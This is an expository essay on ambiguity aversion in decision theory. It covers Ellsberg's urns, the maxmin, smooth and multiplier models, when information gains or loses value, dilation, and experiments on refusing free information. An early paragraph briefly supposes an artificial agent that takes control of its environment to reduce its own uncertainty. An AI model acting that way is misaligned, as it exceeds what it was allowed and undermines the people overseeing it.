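# Ambiguity aversion as a motive to gather information and make the environment predictable

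## Ambiguity, ambiguity aversion and four ways to respond to it

In decision theory, ambiguity is uncertainty about which probabilities are right. A roulette player faces only risk, because the chance of each number is known. A company funding a new line of research also faces ambiguity, because it does not know its chances of success. People who prefer options with known probabilities to comparable options with unknown ones are ambiguity-averse. Economists took up the subject after Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described simple bets on which many sensible people make choices that violate the standard theory of rational choice.

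An agent that dislikes ambiguity can benefit from understanding its world better. It might buy information, monitor the people around it, or change its surroundings to make them predictable. It might also avoid whatever it does not understand, and so never learn about it. Which response it chooses matters for artificial agents as well as for people, because a machine that took control of its environment to reduce its uncertainty would pose a different problem from one that stuck to what it knew.

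### Ellsberg's urns

An experimenter has two urns, each containing 100 balls that are either red or black. The first urn has 50 of each color. The second has an undisclosed mix, with anywhere from 0 to 100 red balls. The experimenter offers $100 to anyone who draws a ball of a named color.

Within either urn, most people do not care which color they bet on. When the experimenter asks them to bet on red and lets them pick the urn, most prefer the urn with the known mix, and they prefer it again when the color is black. Suppose such a person assigns probability p to drawing red from the unknown urn. All the bets pay the same, so preferring the known urn for red means that p is below one half. Preferring it for black means that 1 − p is below one half, so p would also have to be above one half, which is impossible.

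In a theorem published in 1954, Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices obey a short list of axioms acts as if they had given every event a single probability and then maximized expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how much they value each outcome. People who take the known urn both times must therefore be breaking one of the axioms. Ellsberg reported that many of them, including Savage himself, still wanted to break it after thinking it over.

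A variant with one urn shows which axiom people's choices violate. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". But the second pair of bets is the first pair with a prize for yellow added to both bets. The two bets in each pair pay the same if yellow comes up, so under Savage's sure-thing principle, yellow should not affect the choice between them. People's choices violate this principle because adding the prize for yellow turns the bet on black, whose chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 2/3, into a bet with a chance of exactly 2/3.

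Risk aversion cannot explain any of this. A risk-averse person takes $45 for certain over an even chance of $100. But both of Ellsberg's urns offer the same two prizes, and someone who thought the unknown urn gave even odds would see the same risk in both. *The Strength of Sensitivity to Ambiguity* (Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji, 2018) measures aversion to risk and aversion to ambiguity in money. A person's risk premium is the average payoff of a gamble minus the sure sum the person would accept instead. The ambiguity premium is how much less the person values the gamble than someone who has the same beliefs and attitude to risk but does not mind ambiguity. On average the two premiums were about equal, though subjects varied a great deal. Older two-urn experiments, which measured the difference more crudely, found an average ambiguity premium of roughly 14 percent of a bet's expected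 value, against about 17 percent for risk.

### Three models

Theorists have proposed many rules that reproduce Ellsberg's choices. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, a handbook chapter by Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), sets out about a dozen. Three of them matter most here, and we can compare them using one bet, which pays $100 if a red ball comes out of the unknown urn. Let the utility u of $100 be 1 and the utility of nothing be 0, so the same bet on the known urn has a value of 0.5.

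Maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, replaces the single probability with a set C of probability distributions that the agent considers possible. The value of an option f is its expected utility under the worst of them:

V(f) = min E_p[u(f)], with the minimum taken over every p in C.

Suppose the agent thinks that between 30 and 70 percent of the balls are red. A bet on red then has a value of 0.3, and so does a bet on black, because the worst case for black is an urn with 70 percent red. Both values are below 0.5, which produces Ellsberg's pattern. If the agent thinks any mix is possible, both bets have a value of 0, and the agent evaluates a bet on black as though the urn held no black balls.

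The smooth ambiguity model of Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji (2005) is less drastic. Here the agent does weigh the candidate distributions against each other, with weights μ, but it passes the expected utility under each one through a curve φ before averaging:

V(f) = E_μ[ φ( E_p[u(f)] ) ].

If φ bends downward, as a square root does, spread between the candidates lowers the average. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to an urn with 30 percent red and an urn with 70 percent red. The average of √0.3 and √0.7 is 0.692, while an urn known to be 50 percent red gives √0.5, or 0.707. Squaring 0.692 returns it to the original scale, so the ambiguous bet is worth 0.479, compared with 0.5 for the known urn. If φ is a straight line, there is no penalty and the agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer.

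Multiplier preferences, which Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced into economics, rely on two ideas from information theory. The entropy of a probability distribution, −Σ p log p, measures how unpredictable an outcome is. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of a distribution p from a reference distribution q, written D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), measures how poorly q describes outcomes that come from p. It is zero when p and q are the same and grows as p puts more weight on outcomes that are nearly impossible under q.

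Hansen and Sargent's agent has a best guess q but does not fully trust it. It considers every other distribution too, and discounts each one according to its distance from the guess:

V(f) = min { E_p[u(f)] + θ·D(p‖q) }, with the minimum taken over all p.

One can imagine an opponent who chooses the odds to hurt the agent but incurs a penalty θ for each unit of divergence from the agent's guess q. If q is an even mix and θ is 1, with natural logarithms, the opponent does best by lowering the chance of red to about 0.27. The penalty adds 0.11, so the bet has a value of 0.38. A larger θ means more trust in the guess and moves the value back toward 0.5. The known urn keeps its value of 0.5 only because the agent takes stated odds at face value. Machina and Siniscalchi point out that, among bets without stated odds, this agent chooses exactly like an expected-utility maximizer with a stronger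 dislike of risk. An observer who saw only those bets therefore could not tell doubt about the model from dislike of risk.

The three values (0.3, 0.479 and 0.38) depend on the set, the curve and the penalty chosen for the illustration, so they do not rank the models by severity. The models also differ in which evidence raises the bet's value. For a maxmin agent betting on red, only evidence against the least favorable mixes raises it, and ruling out the most favorable ones has no effect. In the smooth model, any evidence that narrows the spread of possible mixes without changing their average raises the bet's value.

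### How common and how strong the attitude is

Ambiguity aversion is easy to find in the standard urn task. Machina and Siniscalchi list experiments with business owners, trade union leaders, actuaries and executives as well as students, all with the same overall result. But the aversion shrinks considerably when people price each bet separately instead of choosing between two bets side by side, so some of it seems to come from the comparison.

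A much richer set of choices suggests that ambiguity aversion is mild on average and varies between people. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed a portfolio experiment in which 154 subjects each made 50 decisions, dividing a budget among three securities at varying prices. Each security paid out in one of three states. Subjects knew that one state had a probability of 1/3 and that the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in unknown proportions. Subjects could avoid all exposure to ambiguity by buying equal amounts of the two securities with unknown odds, and some did almost exactly that, round after round.

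Dembo and colleagues then compared how closely two models matched each subject's choices. The first combined a single uniform probability over the three states with any orderly attitude to risk, whether or not it fit expected utility. The second was a multiple-prior model with a weight α on the worse of the two unknown states. At α = 1/2 this model is ordinary expected utility, and as α approaches 1 it approaches the most extreme form of maxmin. The multiple-prior model did better for 42.9 percent of subjects, the single-probability model did better for 44.8 percent, and the two tied for the rest. The best-fitting α was typically just above 1/2 and was below 0.65 for nearly everyone.

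The model behind the 42.9 percent fits people who like ambiguity (a weight below 1/2) as well as people who are averse to it, so the figure is not a count of ambiguity-averse people. Noise alone doesn't explain the pattern, because allowing multiple priors improved the fit more for the real subjects than for simulated subjects who followed a single probability with random errors.

Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann went further and asked whether the urn task is representative at all. *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception* (2015) reports an experiment in which 501 people chose between a bag of colored chips with known proportions and a bag with unknown ones. Each participant saw only one type of bet and had picked a winning color before learning the rules, so nobody had reason to suspect a rigged bag. The bets involved gains or losses, and the chance was one in two (bags with two colors) or one in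 ten (bags with ten). The table gives the results for bets that involved only a gain or only a loss.

| Bet | Chose the unknown bag | Close to neutral | Chose the unknown bag, among those not neutral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win €20, chance 50% | 38.9% | 62.9% | 15.4% |
| Lose €20, chance 50% | 47.9% | 77.5% | 64.7% |
| Win €20, chance 10% | 57.7% | 70.2% | 71.4% |
| Lose €20, chance 10% | 63.0% | 66.7% | 28.0% |

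Only the top row, Ellsberg's own case, shows aversion in the sample as a whole. That aversion is slight, since the median participant treated the unknown bag as equivalent to a known 48 percent chance. Most people in every row were almost neutral, although the test could not distinguish truly neutral people from slightly averse ones. The remaining participants were averse to ambiguity about an even chance of winning and about a small chance of losing, but sought it out in the other two cases. There were only about 17 to 25 of these participants in each row, but the pattern agrees with earlier experiments. A natural explanation is that when the chance of a prize is only one in ten, people who don't know the exact odds can hope they are better. The journal version, *Ambiguity aversion is not universal* (2018), draws the same conclusion.

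Kocher and colleagues also found no significant correlation between people's attitudes to ambiguity and to risk, which is further reason to treat the two as separate traits. The split between gains and losses appears across countries. In *Off the charts*, l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2018) tested almost 3,000 students in 30 countries and found ambiguity aversion everywhere for gains but a much weaker aversion for losses. The premise that "agents dislike ambiguity" therefore holds only for some people and some bets, and the dislike is usually not very strong.

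### Four responses

How an ambiguity-averse agent can respond to ambiguity depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Epistemic uncertainty can be removed by learning, while aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that remains however much the agent learns. Uncertainty about the mix of balls in the unknown urn is epistemic, since anyone can resolve it by tipping out the balls and looking. Uncertainty about which ball a blind draw will produce is aleatoric. Ambiguity is epistemic, but not all epistemic uncertainty is ambiguity. For example, the millionth digit of π is fixed, so uncertainty about it is purely epistemic, but someone who gives each of the ten digits a one-in-ten chance and is content to bet on that basis faces no ambiguity.

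Ambiguity aversion is therefore a preference for known odds, not for predictable outcomes. Ambiguity-averse people choose the urn with 50 red and 50 black balls, even though a draw from it has an entropy of one bit, the maximum for two colors, and so is as hard to predict as possible.

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each possible action, to every situation the agent might face. "Always bet on the known urn" is a policy, and so is "draw ten balls from the unknown urn and then bet on whichever color came up more often". A reward is a number the agent receives after it acts that represents how well things went. A learning system adjusts its policy to increase the total reward it expects over time.

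An agent that dislikes uncertainty can respond by learning more, for example by sampling the urn or looking inside. Small samples do not help much. Ellsberg observed that people who had seen two red and two black balls drawn from the unknown urn became slightly less reluctant to bet on it, but would still pay much less for that bet than for one on the known urn.

Another response is to avoid the ambiguity by choosing the known urn and ignoring the other. In Truman Bewley's general theory of this kind of caution, an agent leaves its current position only for an alternative that is better under every probability distribution it considers possible. An agent that considers more distributions possible therefore stays where it is more often.

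The agent can also hedge, which leaves the uncertainty in place but stops it from mattering. Someone who bets $50 on red and $50 on black collects $50 whatever the urn contains. The subjects who bought equal amounts of the two ambiguous securities were doing the same thing. A player can also hedge by letting a coin toss decide which color wins, which gives an even chance of winning whatever the mix. Howard Raiffa, an early critic, used such coin tosses to argue that preferring the known urn makes no sense. *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (Akita and Nakamura, 2025) explains how the order of events complicates his argument. If the player tosses the coin after the ball is drawn, the chance of winning is one half whichever color came up, but tossing it beforehand leaves the player with a bet on red or a bet on black, both of which are ambiguous. Akita and Nakamura model a person who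 actively dislikes the early toss because it makes the payoff depend on more unknowns without protecting against any of them.

Finally, the agent can change the world to remove the uncertainty, for example by emptying the urn and refilling it with 50 balls of each color. Outside the laboratory, the nearest equivalent is what economists call self-protection, meaning effort that makes a loss less likely. Kocher and colleagues cite theoretical work in which ambiguity aversion changes how much self-protection people undertake. But changing the world in this way does not necessarily show ambiguity aversion. Anyone free to refill the urn before betting on red would put in 100 red balls to win the $100, whether or not they disliked ambiguity.

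Ambiguity aversion alone does not determine which of these responses an agent chooses. Suppose the maxmin agent, with its range of 30 to 70 percent red, has utility proportional to money. It values a bet on the unknown urn at $30. Switching to the known urn raises the value to $50, as does splitting the stake or refilling the unknown urn with an even mix. Looking inside before betting on the more common color is also worth $50, because the worst the agent can find is an even split. Since all four responses have the same value, the choice depends on what each one costs and which are available. If the agent can use a known urn for free, it has no reason to pay to look inside the other. If there is no known urn and the agent cannot split its stake, it would pay up to $20 to look. If it must bet on the same urn a thousand times, one look or one refill helps in every round, so either can be worth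 much more.

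## When ambiguity aversion makes information worth more

The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do if it learns something before choosing. In money, it is the most the agent would pay to learn it. For an ambiguity-averse agent betting on an urn, the value of looking inside depends on what it could do with what it learns and on how it would bet without looking.

### Good's theorem

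The standard result concerns agents that do not mind ambiguity. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good gave a short proof that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that holds a single probability distribution, updates it by Bayes' rule and maximizes expected utility. The agent can pick an act a now, or it can first make an observation, with possible results e, and pick afterward. Let EU(a | e) be the expected utility of an act once the agent has seen the result e. The two plans have these values:

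Choosing now: max_a Σ_e P(e)·EU(a | e)

Looking first: Σ_e P(e)·max_a EU(a | e)

An agent that chooses before seeing a result needs one act that does well on average over all the possible results. If it looks first, it can pick the best act for each result, and it can always ignore what it saw. Looking first is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better if some result would lead the agent to switch to a better act.

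An urn is equally likely to be 20 or 80 percent red, and an agent wins a prize with a utility of 1 if it correctly guesses the color of the next ball. Without information, betting on either color has a value of 0.5. If the agent learns the mix, it bets on the more common color and wins with probability 0.8, so the information is worth 0.30. If it had to bet on red, the information would be worth nothing because it could not change the bet.

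The proof of Good's theorem assumes that the observation has no drawback the agent cares about and does not affect the events that determine the payoff. A poker player who openly looks at an opponent's cards breaks the second condition, because the opponent will then bet differently. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz disputes the proof's assumptions and denies that its conclusion holds in general.

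### What ambiguity aversion adds

For an ambiguity-averse agent that follows the smooth model with a square root as its curve φ, an uninformed bet on the 20/80 urn is worth the square of the average of √0.2 and √0.8, which is 0.45. With information, the agent wins with probability 0.8 whichever mix it finds. Because that probability doesn't vary, φ doesn't lower the bet's value, and the bet is worth 0.8. The information is therefore worth 0.35 to this agent, 0.05 more than to an ambiguity-neutral one, because ambiguity had lowered the value of the uninformed bet by 0.05.

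The table repeats the calculation for urns with a narrower and a wider spread.

| Possible shares of red | Uninformed bet, averse agent | Informed bet | Value of information, neutral agent | Value of information, averse agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% or 60% | 0.495 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.105 |
| 20% or 80% | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 0% or 100% | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Both agents value information more when the mixes are further apart, because it then helps them more in choosing a color. The difference between their valuations also grows, from 0.005 to 0.25. Stronger ambiguity aversion widens this difference too. With a logarithm for φ, which bends more sharply than a square root, information about the 20/80 urn is worth 0.40. A maxmin agent values the uninformed bet at 0.2, so it would gain 0.60.

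Snow (2010), in *Ambiguity and the value of information*, proved in general, for a version of the smooth model, that information that resolves ambiguity is worth more when there is more ambiguity and when the agent is more averse to it. Snow compared situations with the same average odds but different spreads around them. A wider spread or a φ that bends more lowers the value of the ambiguous bet but doesn't affect a bet with known odds, so the agent gains more by exchanging the ambiguous bet for the known one. An agent that likes ambiguity would pay to avoid the exchange.

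In Snow's model, the ambiguity-averse agent values even information that cannot change its choice. If it has to bet on red, it would still give up 0.05 to replace the 20/80 urn with one it knows is half red.

Hedging can remove the extra value that ambiguity aversion gives to information. If the averse agent can let a coin toss pick which color to bet on, and treats the toss as if it came after the draw, it values the bet at 0.5. Information is then worth 0.30, as it is for the neutral agent. A free bet on a known 50/50 urn has the same effect.

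### What people would pay

Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *The Price for Information about Probabilities and its Relation with Capacities*, proposed measuring ambiguity aversion by the price a person would pay to learn the probabilities. A player faces a bet that pays a high prize if a ball drawn from an urn is the winning color and a low prize otherwise. The player knows how many balls there are but not the mix of colors, and can pay a price V to learn the exact mix. In the first version of the problem, the player has to play the bet either way, so knowing the mix has no practical use.

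Their model is Choquet expected utility, in which an agent gives each event a weight v, and the weights of "green" and "blue" can add up to less than one. The shortfall measures ambiguity aversion. For a risk-neutral player, it determines the price:

1 − v(green) − v(blue) = 2V / (high prize − low prize)

With prizes of $100 and nothing, a player who gives each color a weight of 0.3 has a shortfall of 0.4 and would pay $20. The most averse player possible gives each color a weight of zero and would pay $50. If the player knows that an urn of 100 balls holds at least 30 of each color, no rational player would pay more than $20.

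Risk aversion lowers the price a player will pay to learn the odds. The player takes a certain loss in exchange for a lottery that is just as risky as the original bet, so a player who dislikes risk more will pay less. A risk-averse person might therefore pay little to learn the odds even if they strongly dislike ambiguity.

In the second version, only a player who buys the information can decline to play and save the entry fee. Information now has value even for someone who is neutral about ambiguity. Suppose the fee is $60 and every mix is equally likely. After buying the information, a player neutral about both risk and ambiguity will decline unless more than 60 percent of the balls win. This avoids an expected loss of about $18, which is the value of the information. For risk-neutral players who dislike ambiguity, Attanasi and Montesano show that the price combines this option value with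 a payment for escaping ambiguity. The option value rises with the entry fee and with the amount of ambiguity.

Attanasi and Montesano (2012), in *The price for information about probabilities and its relation with risk*, explain how to run the two problems in a laboratory but report no results. Such a test would have to rule out other reasons for paying. Bricet (2018), in *The price for instrumentally valuable information*, cites an experiment by Eliaz and Schotter in which people paid for information that would not affect their decision, and another by Hoffman in which participants' overconfidence in what they already knew kept demand for information low.

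Bricet's own design lets subjects learn from samples instead of telling them the mix. It uses three bags, each holding 100 balls that are either blue or red. The first holds 50 of each color. For the second, a participant sets the number of balls of one color by drawing one of 101 chips numbered 0 to 100, so all 101 mixes are equally likely. For the third, the number comes from a pool of 200 chips, of which the subjects have seen only 101, so nobody can work out the odds. A winning bet pays €15 and a losing one €5. Subjects compare a bet on each bag with various sure sums, which reveals how much the bet is worth to them. For the second and third bags, they do this without information and again with samples of 1, 5, 20, 50 and 200 balls drawn with replacement. The value of a sample is how much it raises what the bet is worth to them.

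A subject who is neutral about both risk and ambiguity, and who considers all mixes equally likely, would value a single draw at about €1.70 and complete knowledge of the mix at only about €2.50. The first ball therefore provides about two thirds of the value of complete knowledge, and most of any effect of ambiguity aversion would have to appear as prices above these figures. Bricet predicts that longer samples are worth more and that ambiguity-averse subjects value them more than others do, but the paper contains no data.

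Subjects in this design must also commit to a rule for which color they will bet on before they see any draws. The statistician David Blackwell ranked one signal above another if adding noise to the first reproduces the second. Twenty draws outrank five, for example, because anyone can discard fifteen of them. Blackwell showed that every expected-utility maximizer values the higher-ranked signal at least as much. Li and Zhou extended the result to a broad class of ambiguity-averse agents, but only if they can commit to a plan. Without commitment, an ambiguity-averse agent may expect to abandon its plan once it sees the draws, so the information can have negative value.

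In *The impact of information that reduces ambiguity on the use of pesticides* (2018), Couture, Lemarié and colleagues had 25 farmers and 59 agricultural students decide whether to spray a crop at 14 different treatment costs. In the most ambiguous round, participants knew only that the chance of a pest attack was between 10 and 50 percent. In other rounds, they knew a narrower range or that the chance was exactly 30 percent. Participants didn't buy information, so the researchers inferred its value from the spraying decisions. The table gives their estimates in euros per hectare. For comparison, an undamaged, unsprayed crop earned €380.

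| What the participant learns | Everyone | Ambiguity-averse or neutral | Ambiguity-loving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The chance is exactly 30% | 3.3 | 11.1 | −15.2 |
| The chance is between 20% and 40% | 0.9 | 4.4 | −7.3 |
| Which half of the range it lies in | 2.2 | 5.5 | −5.5 |

The averages are so small because about 30 percent of the participants were ambiguity-loving. The signs in the last two columns are weak evidence for Snow's result because the model used for the estimates already implies that narrowing the range helps people who dislike ambiguity and hurts people who like it. The researchers also used the same spraying decisions to sort participants into the two groups.

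A later experiment on forest management, reported in *Decisions under ambiguities and value of information* (Brunette, Couture and Loisel, 2025), found that ambiguity aversion had no significant effect on the value of information that removed one source of ambiguity. That value was positive, and ambiguity aversion did affect how participants managed the forest. A forestry model by the same researchers (Loisel, Brunette and Couture, 2025) gives one reason why the value may be small. In the model, one type of ambiguity did not change the best age at which to cut trees, so information that resolved it was worth almost nothing.

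### When the benefit of information is itself ambiguous

In the 20/80 example, the informed agent wins with probability 0.8 whichever mix it finds, so the benefit of looking is certain in advance. The benefit is no longer certain if the agent can bet only on red, either from the 20/80 urn or from a known urn that is half red. Without information, the averse agent takes the known urn, which wins with probability 0.5. If it looks and finds 80 percent red, it switches and its chance of winning rises to 0.8. If it finds 20 percent red, it stays with the known urn and gains nothing. A neutral agent values looking at 0.15, but the agent with the square-root curve values it at only 0.14, because the benefit depends on which mix is the real one. A maxmin agent considers only the worst case, so it values looking at zero.

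In this case, ambiguity aversion lowers the value of information because the agent already had a safe alternative, and the informed plan exposes the agent to ambiguity.

Mele and Sangiorgi (2015), in *Uncertainty, Information Acquisition, and Price Swings in Asset Markets*, found a similar effect among traders. Their traders follow the maxmin rule, do not know the average payoff of an asset, and can pay for information about it. If nobody else has bought the information, the price does not reflect it, and an informed trader has an advantage only if the true expected return differs from the one uninformed traders have built into the price. Before paying, the trader cannot attach a probability to such a difference and so gives the advantage little weight.

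The incentive to gather information changes as more traders become informed. The price then reflects both what they know and random changes in supply, and a trader who does not know how the asset's payoffs are distributed cannot tell whether a low price is a bargain or a sign of bad news. Mele and Sangiorgi illustrate the problem with Ellsberg's three-color urn, where a bet on "black or yellow" has a known 2/3 chance of winning. If the player then learns that the ball is not black, the bet wins only if the ball is yellow, and the chance of that could be anything from 0 to 2/3, depending on the mix. Someone who knows the mix can calculate the new odds, but everyone else no longer knows their chance of winning.

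Prices serve as the news in the market, so resolving ambiguity becomes more valuable as prices become more informative. In the standard model of Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz (1980), information becomes less valuable as more traders acquire it, because the others can learn from the price for free. With enough ambiguity, Mele and Sangiorgi's effect outweighs this one. A small increase in uncertainty can then cause a rush to buy information and a large swing in prices. When Mele and Sangiorgi repeated the analysis with the smooth model, their effect appeared only if traders were averse to ambiguity.

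Results also depend on whether the agent counts its uncertainty about what it will learn. The information Snow considers does not change the average odds, so an agent that must bet on red exchanges an ambiguous urn for a known even chance. But an agent that looks into the 20/80 urn will find either 20 or 80 percent red, not 50. If it applies φ to those two possible findings, its forced bet on red is worth 0.45 whether it looks or not, so it would pay nothing to look.

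Research on genetic testing shows how much this choice matters. Felder and Sevim (2024), in *Value and demand for genetic information and ambiguity aversion revisited*, found that in the smooth model ambiguity aversion makes a test more valuable to people who think they are unlikely to carry a mutation. When the model is extended so that people are averse to uncertainty about the test result itself, the test loses value and some people avoid it. Hoy, Peter and Richter (2014), in *Take-up for genetic tests and ambiguity*, showed that ambiguity-averse people never take a free test that would not affect their decisions, whereas an expected-utility maximizer would be indifferent.

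## Why an ambiguity-averse agent may refuse free information

An ambiguity-averse agent may turn down free information, and may even pay to avoid it, when the information bears directly on a bet it is about to make. This can happen when the information rules out some outcomes but does not settle which of the rest will occur, because such partial information can make the agent less sure of the odds than before.

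### Dilation

An experimenter draws a ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls, and an assistant who has seen the ball names its color. Nobody knows how honest the assistant is, and the chance of a true report could be anything from 20 to 80 percent. Before the report, the chance of red is exactly 50 percent. If the assistant says "red", the ball is red only if the report is true, and if the assistant says "black", the ball is red only if the report is false. After either report, the chance of red could be anything from 20 to 80 percent.

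Statisticians call this dilation, meaning that the range of probabilities an agent considers widens whatever the new information is. A maxmin agent values a bet on either color at 0.5 before the report and at 0.2 afterward. It can foresee the drop, so it would give up as much as 0.3 to avoid hearing the report. *Ambiguous Information and Dilation* (Shishkin and Ortoleva, 2019) uses the same numbers for messages that may be true or misleading. The calculation assumes that the agent updates its set of probabilities by a common rule, applying Bayes' rule to each distribution separately and keeping all the results.

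### How learning a color can destroy a hedge

Truthful information can have the same effect. Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020) designed an urn with 21 balls to show this in *A Test of Information Aversion*. Five green balls carry the number 1 and five blue balls carry the number 2. Each of the other 11 is either green with a 3 or blue with a 4, in unknown proportion. A bet on "3 or 4" has an 11/21 chance of winning whatever the proportion, because all 11 of these balls carry one of those numbers. A bet on "1 or 2" has a 10/21 chance.

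Now suppose the player learns that the ball is green, so it must be marked 1 or 3. If the urn holds n balls marked 3, it holds 5 + n green balls, and the chance of a 3 is n/(5 + n). Since n could be anything from 0 to 11, the player no longer knows the odds of either bet. The same calculation applies to a blue ball, with 4s in place of 3s.

Kops and Pasichnichenko paid a player who did not know the color €10 for a winning bet and €4 for a losing one. A player who knew the color received 50 cents more in either case. The table shows how a maxmin agent with utility proportional to money would value the bets.

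| | Chance that "1 or 2" wins | Chance that "3 or 4" wins | Better bet in the worst case | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Color unknown | 10/21 | 11/21 | "3 or 4" | €7.14 |
| Color known | 5/16 to 1 | 0 to 11/16 | "1 or 2" | €6.38 |

The agent gives up the 50 cents to avoid learning the color. If the prizes were the same whether or not it learned the color, it would pay up to €1.27 to stay ignorant.

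After seeing green, the agent worries that the urn has no 3s, whereas after seeing blue it would worry that the urn has no 4s. The two fears can't both be right, because 11 balls are numbered either 3 or 4. As long as the agent doesn't know the color, a shortage of 3s means a surplus of 4s, and the two cancel out.

The loss depends on how much the agent doubts. An agent that is sure the urn holds between four and seven 3s would need a bonus of about 48 cents to accept the information, so it would narrowly accept the 50 cents offered. An agent with a single probability distribution that treats 3s and 4s alike still gives "3 or 4" a chance of 11/21 after hearing the color, so it would readily accept the information and the extra 50 cents.

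### What people do

Kops and Pasichnichenko gave 115 people in Heidelberg five choices and paid them for one picked at random. In the first, participants bet on "1 or 2" or on "3 or 4" without knowing the ball's color. The second offered the same bets, with the 50-cent bonus, on another urn that fit the same description. The experimenter had already drawn a ball from this urn, announced its color and left it on the table with its number hidden. In the third choice, participants decided which of their two bets to keep. The last two choices tested for ambiguity aversion. The fourth was between a bet on 1 and a bet on 3, and the fifth was between a bet on "1 or 4" and a bet on "3 or 4".

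In the third choice, 61.7 percent gave up the bonus and kept the bet with the unknown color. Of the 39 participants who were ambiguity-averse by the last two choices, 77 percent did so, compared with 54 percent of the others. But 41 of the 71 people who refused were not ambiguity-averse by this test, and some of them may have found the second urn harder to think about. The journal version, *Testing negative value of information and ambiguity aversion* (Kops and Pasichnichenko, 2023), concludes that neither a dislike of complexity nor doubts about the information's reliability can explain the results. It again finds that information can have negative value when it prevents hedging, and that this is correlated with ambiguity aversion.

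Shishkin and Ortoleva found much less evidence of information aversion. Their subjects priced a $20 bet on the color of a ball from an urn with known even odds, then priced such a bet again after a computer had named the ball's color. The computer told the truth or lied depending on a chip drawn from a bag of unknown makeup. The theory predicts that ambiguity-averse subjects will lower their prices, but most did not change them, and they typically valued the message at zero. Subjects who liked ambiguity raised their prices substantially, as predicted.

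One explanation Shishkin and Ortoleva consider is that people choose whether to process information, and ignore it when it would only make them less sure. This might account for the difference between the two experiments, since a message that may well be false is probably easier to ignore than a green ball on the table.

### Li's theorem

People often decline free information outside the laboratory too. Li (2020), in *Preferences for partial information and ambiguity*, cites a study in which 40 percent of adults from families with hereditary breast and ovarian cancer refused their genetic test results. Dread of bad news could explain these refusals without ambiguity aversion. Li asks which preferences would make an agent dislike partial information even if it felt no such dread.

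Li's agent works backward. For each piece of news it might receive, it finds the sure payment it would then value as much as the bet. It then values the whole prospect as if it were going to receive those payments.

Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Suppose a maxmin agent knows that at least 15 are black and at least 15 are yellow. A bet that pays 1 if the ball drawn is black or yellow is worth 2/3 to the agent. Suppose the agent then expects to hear, before the final result, whether the ball is yellow. If it is, the bet is worth 1. If it isn't, the worst case is an urn with only 15 black balls, where the chance of black is 15/45, so the bet is worth 1/3. Before the news arrives, the agent therefore values the bet as a prospect that pays 1 if the ball is yellow and 1/3 otherwise. The worst case for that prospect is an urn with only 15 yellow balls, which gives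 it a value of 4/9. Expecting the news lowers the bet's value by a third because the agent combines two worst cases that cannot both be true, since an urn with only 15 black balls has 45 yellow ones.

Li calls the relevant property Event Complementarity. An agent's preferences have this property if replacing any bet's payoffs within any event, such as "the ball is not yellow", with the sure payment the agent considers equivalent never makes the bet more attractive to the agent. In the example, the original bet is worth 0.667 and the altered one 0.444. Li proved that an agent who works backward in this way never prefers partial information to no information, for any bet, if and only if its preferences have this property.

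Ambiguity aversion guarantees the property in the maxmin model but not in every model. Multiplier preferences obey the sure-thing principle, under which the replacement makes no difference, so an agent with those preferences is indifferent to partial information about a fixed bet. In the smooth model, the result depends on the bet. Suppose φ is a logarithm and the agent gives equal weight to an urn with 20 black and 40 yellow balls and one with 40 black and 20 yellow. Learning whether the ball is yellow lowers the value of a bet on "black or yellow" from 0.667 to 0.659 but raises the value of a bet on black alone from 0.314 to 0.324. Li shows more generally that an ambiguity-averse agent of this type dislikes partial information about bets whose odds it knows. The maxmin agent's loss in the urn examples is far larger than these changes, and much of it comes from the maxmin rule's focus on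 the worst case.

Being able to act on the news doesn't always make up for the loss. An earlier version of the paper, *Preferences for Information and Ambiguity* (Li, 2013), lets the maxmin agent choose between the bet on "black or yellow" and a sure payment of 0.49. If the agent hears that the ball is not yellow, it takes the payment. This raises the value of the informed plan from 0.444 to 0.575, which is still less than the 0.667 from betting without the news.

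### Is refusing information irrational?

In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue against treating Ellsberg's choices as rational. If those choices are rational, they say, then so are aversion to information and sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs, which most economists would consider absurd or irrational.

The 21-ball urn supports the objection. Good's theorem holds partly because an expected-utility maximizer can always ignore what it learns and carry out its original plan. If a maxmin agent considers every mix possible, it plans to bet on "3 or 4", but once it hears the ball's color, whether green or blue, it prefers "1 or 2" and would pay up to €1.88 to switch. Its preferences are dynamically inconsistent, meaning that its later choices don't carry out its earlier plans.

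Marciano Siniscalchi replies by accepting that the agent changes its mind. In his theory, which Li contrasts with her own, a sophisticated agent foresees what it will later prefer and chooses the best plan that it will follow. For such an agent, refusing the information is a sensible way to protect its plan from its future self, and it may also want fewer options for the same reason. This makes refusal a coherent strategy, but it doesn't explain why the agent should have conflicting preferences.

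The Heidelberg data only partly support this explanation. Between the first two choices, 51 percent of the ambiguity-averse participants switched bets, compared with 28 percent of the others. But people who refused the information were not significantly more likely to have switched than people who accepted it.

Li's agent never changes its mind, because if it expects to be told the color, it prefers "1 or 2" from the start. Li drops the assumption that an agent cares only about its final payoffs and their odds, and lets it also care about how the uncertainty resolves. The agent can therefore value the same bet differently depending on whether it expects information.

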